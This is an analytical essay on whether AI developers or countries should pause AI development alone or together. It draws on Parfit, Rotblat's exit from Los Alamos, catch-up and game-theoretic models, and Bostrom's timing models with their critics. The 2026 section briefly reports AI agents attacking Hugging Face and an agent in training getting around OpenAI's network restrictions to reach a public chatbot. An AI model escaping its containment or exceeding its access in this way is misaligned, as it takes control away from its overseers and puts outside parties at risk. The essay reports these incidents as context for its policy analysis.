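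In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the appeal to groups. He now said that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but that neither individual act is wrong when judged by its actual effects. Whether each man deserves blame depends on what he intended and had reason to expect. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made the other more likely to shoot. Similarly, a developer that helped start a race may be to blame for that, even if its rivals would now continue without it.

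The draft also helps a developer decide whether to refuse alone. If a lone refusal does no harm and a joint one would do good, each developer should refuse as long as there is any chance that enough others will. If a lone refusal makes things worse, as it does in the worked example with five developers and less careful rivals, each needs to know what the others will do. That doesn't excuse A from trying to change what they do. In the 1984 book, Parfit argued that someone who does the best he can alone may still fail to do what he should if he could have persuaded a group to do better.

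Others would refuse to build AI for the sake of their own integrity, whatever the consequences. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a related idea with the story of a visitor to a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers will free nineteen if the visitor shoots one. Williams thought it was far from obvious that the visitor should accept. Glover replies that a visitor who refused would be putting his own integrity ahead of other people's lives.

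If a catastrophe killed everyone, the half percentage point of risk that A's refusal adds in the worked example would mean about 40 million expected deaths, which is a great deal of harm to accept in order to avoid taking part. But A reached that figure by judging its rivals to be less careful than itself, and a firm refusal to build would protect it from being misled by an estimate biased in its own favor. A developer that refuses for this reason is deciding about its own conduct and need not claim to have changed anything for humanity.

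### Joseph Rotblat

In 1939, Rotblat feared "that someone would put the idea into practice", according to a passage quoted by The Independent. It didn't occur to him then that he would help to build the bomb himself. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, said that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their project. Rotblat had come to Los Alamos to beat a worse rival, and that argument no longer applied, so he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist who left on moral grounds once it became clear that Germany would fail.

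His departure had no obvious effect on the bomb. The United States tested one the following July and used two in August. He gave up any influence he might have had over its use, but those who stayed had little influence either. Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues petitioned President Truman in July 1945, without success.

Rotblat's refusal couldn't encourage others to refuse at the time, because almost nobody knew why he had left. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick dossier of allegations that he was planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat easily showed that they were false, but the chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

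The later effects were larger. Rotblat moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, which bring scientists together to reduce the nuclear danger, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Leaving probably gave him extra authority. But many scientists who stayed until the bomb was finished also campaigned for international control, so he might have done much of this without leaving.

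Rotblat often wondered why other scientists hadn't left the Manhattan Project too. Some wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. If all the scientists who had joined because of Germany had left together, they might have delayed the bomb. But Rotblat thought scientists with such scruples were a minority and that most were content to let others decide how their work was used, so Groves might have managed without them.

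## What happens when a leading developer or country pauses alone

The Manhattan Project carried on after Rotblat left. Unlike him, a developer well ahead of its rivals may be able to stop for a while and still finish first. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead" and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means stopping even though rivals will overtake. A developer might drop out because it refuses to risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. Burning a lead depends less on principle, but it can last only until rivals catch up.

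Critics say a lone pause lets a less careful rival take the lead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026). The objection is strongest if the pause lasts long enough for a rival to overtake the leader and that rival is more dangerous than the leader would have been.

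### How long a lead lasts

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a single follower. The follower gains a units of capability a month from its own research. It also learns from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the follower catches up after

T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

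Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares the follower's gains from diffusion with its gains from its own research at the moment the leader stops.

Suppose the leader is 100 units ahead. The follower closes 13.2% of the gap each month by diffusion and adds 3.4 units through its own research, so it starts out gaining 16.6 units a month. At that speed it would cover 100 units in six months, and in that sense it is six months behind. But once the leader stops, the follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. After six months the gap is 31 units and the follower gains only 7.5 a month. Near the end, almost all its gains come from its own research. It draws level after 12 months, so a six-month lead can allow a twelve-month pause.

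The twelve-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan takes it and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then works backwards to find that the follower would have to get about 80% of its progress from diffusion for both figures to hold. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader. The case for a long pause by the leader alone therefore depends on the claim that followers mostly copy.

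mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar claim about today's companies. If foreign models depend heavily on what American developers release, those developers could slow down together and still keep their lead. The essay admits that this is speculation and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. That measurement would also replace the weakest number in Gan's model.

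A company only slightly ahead of its rivals gets much less extra time. At the same rate of diffusion, a one-month lead allows a pause of barely more than a month, because the follower has little left to copy and must already be doing most of its own research. A leading country may therefore be able to pause even when its leading company can't do so alone.

The leader could also slow down instead of stopping. In the example, it could cut its speed by four fifths, to 3.4 units a month, and the follower would never quite overtake it. But the gap would keep shrinking, so the leader would have almost no time to pause completely later.

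Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. This assumes the rival starts with equally good algorithms. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on it, or speed up as AI takes over more of the research.

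### What a lone pause does to the risk

Gan then applies the catch-up model to a scenario that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. The scenario assumes that one country developing at full speed with no rival would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure that also comes from the AI Futures Project. It further assumes that safety research lowers the risk of all later systems, and that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Gan stresses that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates of the real risk.

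If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research computing power to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it is 27%. The follower's cooperation reduces the risk very little in the first year. It matters mainly because it lets the pause continue, and a joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%.

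| What the leader does | Risk if the danger ends when the first country finishes | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and works on safety | 29% | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Slows down, using 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
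| Slows down just enough to keep each month's risk under a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Pauses for 24 months together with the follower | 7% | 79% |

A pause without extra safety work does little good, and a badly timed slowdown can do harm. The monthly ceiling would reduce the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% if the leader had no rival. But it slows development near the end, when the systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up by building a less safe system.

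The middle column depends on the strong assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other one, for example through what Gan calls a defensive intervention. If that intervention means shutting down the follower's project, the low figures depend on the leader coercing its rival later as well as restraining itself now. Without the assumption, a lone pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

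The leader also has to finish first. In this scenario, the follower has caught up after 12 months, and the leader still wins only because the follower's own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. The leader couldn't count on that advantage against a rival with similar resources.

Sharing safety research could help a great deal if the danger lasts until both the leader and the follower finish. If the leader pauses alone, the risk would fall from 94% to 62% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed. It would fall to 47% if the follower kept its slower pace but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress. A leader that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to share what it learns, even with its rivals, but Carlsmith notes that safety results can reveal secrets about how to build the systems.

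Other inputs change the numbers a lot. If the full-speed transition took 36 months instead of 18, the leader's best lone pause would leave a 49% risk. If one country's full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, a race would carry a 28% risk, leaving much less risk for any pause to remove.

### Whether a leader has reason to pause alone

Carlsmith gives a simple example of two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect your rival to rush, rushing too is the better choice, because it lowers the risk and gives you more say over the world that survives. If you expect your rival to wait, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to wait.

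This is a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do and by going alone if they don't. A government has a reason to rush whatever its rival does only if it considers the rival's victory nearly as bad as extinction. For example, a government might value extinction at 0, a world it leads at 100, and a shared world halfway between a world it leads and one its rival leads. Rushing while the rival waits would then be worth 50, and waiting together would be worth more than that unless the government valued a world led by its rival at less than about 11.

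Carlsmith adds that a government that assumes its rival will defect may cause it to do so. But some governments may not believe in the danger at all, and these would race regardless.

In Carlsmith's example, waiting while the rival rushes means losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still win if it is far enough ahead. Two states each choose whether to race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which makes their system as safe as possible but slows them down. Depending on the size of the lead and how much each side fears a catastrophe, both may pause, both may race, or both may be willing to pause only if they trust each other. In the remaining case, which the paper calls Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

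A simplified example with invented odds shows how pausing alone can be rational. Suppose the winner gets all the benefits, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but 70% if it pauses alone. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If the frontrunner pauses alone, the risk falls to 4.5%, because a catastrophe then requires the laggard to win and its system to fail. The pause triples the laggard's chance of winning but still removes more than two thirds of the risk. The frontrunner does better by pausing alone if it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 0.6 times as bad as winning would be good. The laggard will keep racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as winning would be good.

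The critics assume the laggard is more reckless. If the laggard's system carries a 30% risk instead of 15%, the frontrunner's pause still lowers the overall risk from 16.5% to 9%, provided the frontrunner keeps a 70% chance of winning. If pausing cuts that chance to 30%, the overall risk rises to 21%. The critics' objection therefore holds for a pause that gives away most of a lead to someone reckless, but not for a shorter one that doesn't.

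Roussel and colleagues find that a joint pause becomes easier to sustain as states fear losing control more, or expect to lose less by coming second. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" to mean an American commitment not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, and they do not cover refusing to develop it. They want to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely, but a country that was behind and believed the promise would also expect to lose less by coming second, and so would have less reason to race.

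Such a promise would be hard to believe. An aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had an overwhelming advantage, and a sincere government might be replaced by an aggressive one. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible while adversaries are still unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage.

### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

A leader might pause alone in the hope that its rival will join in. Gan finds that a joint pause has a time limit too. Computing power keeps growing while both sides wait, so the later a country cheats, the faster it catches up. A follower that secretly broke the pause at its start would need 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months if it waited a year and 5.7 months if it waited two.

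In Gan's example, each country values the joint pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%. As the time available to catch cheating shrinks, inspectors must work faster to keep that chance up, which costs more. After 18.9 months, the inspections would cost more than either country gains from the pause. Halving their cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from starting. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year joint pause, which would need much cheaper inspections or some other change in the terms.

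Gan also finds that an agreement between near equals ends sooner or can't begin. A leader that pauses first to set an example may therefore make the joint pause it wants harder to negotiate, because pausing uses up its lead.

### The record in 2026

In July 2026 the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement warned of the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. OpenAI slowed down anyway that summer, after its AI agents attacked the start-up Hugging Face and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It reported "great cost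 and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI did not hold back for long. It had launched Astra by 11 September, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

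The second pause came after an agent in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS reported in *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October.

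There is some evidence that Anthropic slowed part of its work. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. But the article presents this as a response to Anthropic's own security incidents, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's example had any influence. No public report shows a rival stopping its main training because OpenAI had.

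These pauses are weak evidence about whether a leader could safely use up some of its lead. Apart from the work that OpenAI kept on hold, they lasted less than a month in total. OpenAI also paused to repair its own systems, regardless of what its rivals were doing. Even so, OpenAI says that pausing its most capable models hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

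Amodei asked for slower progress in September without promising that Anthropic would slow down alone. His one unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators ongoing access to the company, much like employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. He left limits on the speed of development to two later steps, in which companies in democratic countries would coordinate and then their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. Giving evaluators access wouldn't slow development by itself, but they could confirm to others that a company had really paused.

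OpenAI has also turned towards coordination. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked at a staff meeting about OpenAI and rival developers pausing voluntarily. The company promises in *AI policy window* to work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support.

Companies that coordinate a slowdown face legal risks that a company pausing alone mostly avoids. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had already written that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. If the suit discourages companies from coordinating, they will be left with pausing alone,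 the kind of restraint they find hardest to sustain.

The US government shows little interest in pausing first. In September President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). If the lead really is that large, the United States could pause briefly with less risk of losing it than a country that is barely ahead. Trump's reply makes more sense if the aim is to keep the lead as large as possible, since even a pause that let the United States finish first would shrink the lead.

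## Weighing AI risk against the risks AI might reduce

If a pause works, it postpones advanced AI for everyone, and humanity then has to survive the wait as well as the arrival. Suppose AI arrives in t years with a transition risk of p(t), which falls over time because safety research continues. Until then humanity faces a background risk of r a year, and AI that arrives safely removes that risk for good. The chance that humanity survives both is

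S(t) = (1 − p(t)) e^(−rt)

### When waiting pays

A little more delay lowers p but exposes humanity to r for longer. Differentiating S(t) gives

S′(t) = e^(−rt) [−p′(t) − r(1 − p(t))]

Here p′ is the yearly change in p, which is negative while safety improves. Waiting raises the chance of survival as long as

−p′/(1 − p) > r

The left side divides the yearly fall in transition risk by the chance that AI arrives safely, because surviving the wait is worth nothing if AI then kills everyone. Bostrom credits this kind of model to Binder (2021).

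With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 10%, the chance of survival without delay is 90%. If a year's delay for safety research cuts the transition risk by 1 percentage point, survival rises to 90.9%. If it cuts the risk by only 0.05 percentage points, survival falls to 89.96%, because the extra year of background risk outweighs the gain. The break-even cut is about 0.09 percentage points a year.

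The possible gain from a year's delay is much larger than the possible loss. Even if safety research achieved nothing in that year, the delay would lower the chance of survival by only 0.09 percentage points, and background risk would take 105 years to add up to the 10% risk that AI carries today.

Safety research probably won't keep cutting the risk by a percentage point every year. Suppose instead that the risk falls each year by a tenth of its current level. Waiting then improves the chance of survival until the transition risk is down to 0.94%, which takes about 22 years and raises the chance of survival to 96.9%. A government that agreed with everyone else about how dangerous AI was, but counted its own overthrow as a catastrophe, might put its background risk at 1% a year. It would launch after about 16 months, with the transition risk still at 8.7%.

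The rule accounts only for the next moment, so it can miss a later breakthrough. If the risk stayed at 10% for five years and then dropped to 5%, following the rule would mean launching today, although waiting five years would raise the chance of survival to 94.5%.

### If AI removes only some of the danger

AI might prevent an engineered pandemic and do nothing about nuclear war. Write r′ for the yearly risk that remains after a safe arrival, including any new danger that AI brings. The chance of surviving a fixed period of T years is then

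(1 − p(t)) e^(−rt) e^(−r′(T − t))

and the rule becomes: wait while −p′/(1 − p) exceeds r − r′. Only the part of the background risk that AI would remove counts against delay.

If AI removes half of the 0.1%, the threshold falls to 0.05%, and waiting becomes slightly better even in the slow case, at 0.056%. If AI removes half but also adds 0.06% a year, for instance by helping terrorists build weapons, the world is more dangerous after AI than before it. Waiting is then safer even if the transition risk never falls, and building AI doesn't improve humanity's chances of survival unless the later danger can be reduced.

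The background risk could also rise during the wait. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of the most advanced kind might spread bioweapons or raise the stakes between rival states enough to start a major war. If the background risk exceeded about 1.1% a year, launching today would be the better choice even in the fast case.

### How large the background risk is

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is the usual starting point. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) reports that Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, with AI accounting for 1 in 10, engineered pandemics for 1 in 30 and natural pandemics for 1 in 10,000. *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (AlterNet, 2020) reports that he gave nuclear war and climate change about 1 in 1,000 each, but thought they were far more likely to kill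 very large numbers of people without ending humanity. Subtracting AI from Ord's total leaves about 7% a century, or 0.07% a year.

Other estimates are lower. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for specialists in these risks and for superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, with 3% from AI. The superforecasters' median estimate was 1%, with 0.38% from AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) that the yearly risk of extinction from natural dangers alone is below 1 in 870,000.

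The table subtracts AI from the totals, which is crude, and assumes that AI would remove all the remaining risk.

| Estimate | Yearly risk from sources other than AI | Yearly cut in a 10% transition risk that makes delay pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | 0.07% | 0.06 point |
| Specialists, 2022 | 0.04% | 0.035 point |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.008% | 0.007 point |
| Natural risks only, 2019 (upper limit) | 0.0001% | 0.0001 point |

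Safety research that cut the risk by 0.05 points a year would justify delay on every figure except Ord's, and research that cut it by a full point a year would justify delay on all of them.

Only the last row rests on much data: the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species usually survive. The other rows are judgements. Ord meant his estimates to show only the right order of magnitude, and *Critical review of The Precipice* quotes him as writing that the top few risks are "among the least well understood". For engineered pandemics, the risk AI might do most to prevent or to cause, the superforecasters' estimate was 1 in 10,000 by 2100, roughly 300 times lower than Ord's for the century. The record of past extinctions cannot settle which estimate is more accurate. These estimates predate the AI systems of 2026, which may have raised the risk from biology or helped to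 contain it.

### Bostrom's model for people now alive

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks when AI should arrive if the aim is to give existing people as many good years as possible. The answer can be very different if the aim is humanity's survival.

Bostrom's first model allows only two choices, launching now or never. The average person has about 40 years left. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

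(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below 97% passes. Most of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The next model lets safety improve while people wait. Write m₀ for the average person's yearly risk of death today (2.5%), m₁ for the risk after a successful launch (0.07%) and k for the rate at which the transition risk declines. Bostrom's formula implies launching once the transition risk has fallen to

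(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The survival model has the same form, with r in place of both m₀ and m₀ − m₁, so the two models differ mainly in whether a year of waiting carries an average person's 2.5% chance of dying or humanity's 0.1% chance of ending. If safety research cuts the transition risk by a tenth of its current level each year, people now alive should accept a launch when that risk is 19%, while waiting until it is below 1% is better for humanity's survival.

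| Transition risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

In the 10% row, launching today means about 800 million expected deaths. Waiting 22 years means nearly 1.4 billion deaths from disease, age and accidents, if AI could have prevented them all from its first day. Counting only those deaths favors launching today. But waiting also raises humanity's chance of having a future from 90% to 97%, and the model counts only the benefit to people who already exist. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, counting future generations, even very long delays could in theory be worth it if they lowered existential risk.

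Bostrom then adds complications, most of which move the date by years instead of decades. Valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the wait in the 20% row from 8 months to 2.6 years. Also assuming that life after AI is twice as good removes the wait. If people care less about their thousandth year than their fiftieth, they should be somewhat more cautious.

People also differ in how much they stand to lose by waiting. By the same formula, someone with 10 years left should accept a launch at a 48% risk, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have an interest in an earlier launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward.

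Better medicine would make waiting for superintelligence less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if deaths from ageing were going to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a 50-year wait would harm people less than a ten-year wait does now.

### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He divides the wait into the time before developers have a system capable of superintelligence and a deliberate pause between having it and deploying it. He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of the pause, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. After perhaps a year, the easy gains run out. In his models, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and speeding up development to reach the pause sooner can be worthwhile.

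An example with invented numbers shows how much of this advice depends on counting only people now alive. Suppose the transition risk is 30%. Each year before the system exists lowers the risk by 5% of its current level, and pausing for a year once the system is built halves the remaining risk. If developers take three years to build the system and then pause, the risk at launch is 12.9%. If they build it in one year and then pause, it is 14.3%.

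Hurrying saves two years but adds 1.4 percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile for people now alive, about 5% of whom would die of ordinary causes in that time, but not for humanity's survival, because the background risk over two years is only 0.2%. The pause itself is worthwhile on either view, because one year halves the risk.

The pause also has to happen, and a developer with rivals close behind may be unable to pause. If the pause didn't happen, the risk at launch would be 28.5% after hurrying and 25.7% after going slowly.

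### What Bostrom's critics say

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the paper's starting point because the model leaves out many people's concern for future generations (Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*). He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks building superintelligence should require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

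Critics on LessWrong made similar points, and some compared the view to that of a person willing to kill others to avoid dying. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as a complete view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and so is worth studying by itself. He added that voters and governments care much more about living citizens than about people who might exist in future millennia. The critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over very long periods. Bostrom is probably right about how governments spend their money, but someone can care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether future people exist.

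Even modest concern for future generations changes the result a lot. One critic reran the timing model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the 50% row of the table above, that sacrifice would extend the wait from 9 years to about 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the first model, it would then be acceptable to kill almost 97% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each. That would be monstrous, but a 97% chance of killing everyone seems worse, since it would probably leave no descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He also thought there might be reasons to treat killing a random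 part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

Some asked why the paper puts no probability on other ways of living longer, such as anti-ageing medicine or cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but thought longevity research had been slow and that few people would choose cryonics. Others pointed out that a badly controlled superintelligence, or people who controlled it for themselves, could do worse than kill everyone. The models leave out such outcomes, and including them would lower every break-even risk.

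Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey: making a bold claim that readers remember, then retreating to a modest one when criticized. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy, and his paper's title mentions existing people. But he also says without qualification that surgery is the right analogy for superintelligence and Russian roulette the wrong one. With a 0.1% background risk, humanity resembles a patient who would probably live for centuries without the operation.

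### Whether faster growth makes the world safer

Economists have weighed AI's risks against the growth it could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction. In his model, society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the extinction risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption.

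How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, grow 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never start the AI.

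Longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. In Jones's second model, the risk of extinction comes all at once, and each doubling of consumption again adds half as much to well-being as the last. A 10% growth rate justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, 10% growth justifies a risk of 29%. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction are measured in the same units, whereas rich people gain little from more consumption.

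When Jones gives more weight to the future, infinite consumption alone justifies even less risk, but infinite consumption and a halved death rate together justify a risk of about 90%. Jones explains that longer lives are worth more when the future counts for more. He keeps the birth rate fixed, so longer lives also make the population grow faster forever, but he argues that the result doesn't depend on this. In a simpler case with the same number of births every year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. He also admits that his model treats the certain death of 10% of people like a 10% chance of losing everyone, which was the LessWrong critic's complaint about Bostrom.

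The original model doesn't include the option of waiting for AI to become safer. Houlden (2024), in an essay also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code the following year, Houlden reported that some pauses were worthwhile.

In Jones's model, a world without AI has no extinction risk, so faster progress can't make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead assume the world is already dangerous. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. If humanity has to pass through a stage that carries a 0.1% yearly risk and lasts 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. At double speed, the stage lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. Stopping halfway would be worst, since the yearly risk would continue indefinitely and eventually lead to extinction.

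This result does not carry over easily to transition risk. Suppose humanity must also make ten dangerous inventions, each with a 1% chance of destroying humanity. If making them sooner doesn't change that chance, going faster still helps because it shortens the dangerous stage. But if going twice as fast leaves less time for precautions and raises the risk of each invention to 1.5%, the total risk stays at about 18%. Above 1.5%, going faster increases the total risk.

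The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. In a passage quoted by 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), it adds that this rate can be finite when faster experimentation raises the risk disproportionately. A positive growth rate is compatible with a long pause on one dangerous technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies willing to pay for safety, so risk rises at first and later falls. In one of their examples, skipping ten years of development at a time when the yearly risk is 0.1% raises humanity's chance of long-run survival from about 65% to 65.7%. Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of the paper treated consumption as the source of the risk. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology instead, according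 to *Summary*, a digest of his paper *High risk, low reward*. The newer version makes risk depend on technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers his objection. But they assume that governments respond to risk in the best way, and they say a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result.

Under the waiting rule, each year of research makes AI safer, whereas in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first growth model, the passage of time makes nothing safer unless technology advances. They also give a case where safety measures improve over time regardless of technology, and there acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival to zero. Laws, treaties and inspection agencies seem likely to develop partly in this way, because negotiations don't speed up as much as computers do.

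*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats faster science as bringing dangerous capabilities forward, which adds a year to the perilous period. Extinction risk then falls overall only if better science permanently lowers the yearly risk by enough to offset that extra year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns speeding up all technology together, so it doesn't directly support speeding up AI alone. They point out that helping vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all of science. A government could pay for vaccines and disease surveillance during a pause in AI, which would make the pause safer by lowering the background risk.

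## Omission bias, status quo bias and the reversal test

The timing models count a death from a launch and a death during a delay as equally bad, but many people blame someone more for causing harm than for letting the same harm happen. People also tend to favour whatever arrangement already exists. If these are errors, some opposition to building AI and some opposition to slowing it down may rest on them.

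### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but might kill some children. People named the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. But Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, report that most people answered well below 9. They would tolerate about 5 on average, and some would tolerate no risk at all. If the vaccine's risk were 6, a typical parent in this group would refuse it and leave the child with the larger risk of 10.

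The reluctance shrank sharply when people learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, so some of them may have been objecting to saving one child at another's expense. That objection has some force against an AI launch that might kill healthy people to save the sick sooner. It is much weaker when both risks are of extinction, because an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would have nearly the same victims as an AI catastrophe that did.

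*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) also found that people were more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine endangered only an unknown "risk group", even though the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the group. The parents in the experiment would have learned nothing by waiting, but a similar reluctance about AI could be reasonable, since safety tests may one day show which systems are dangerous.

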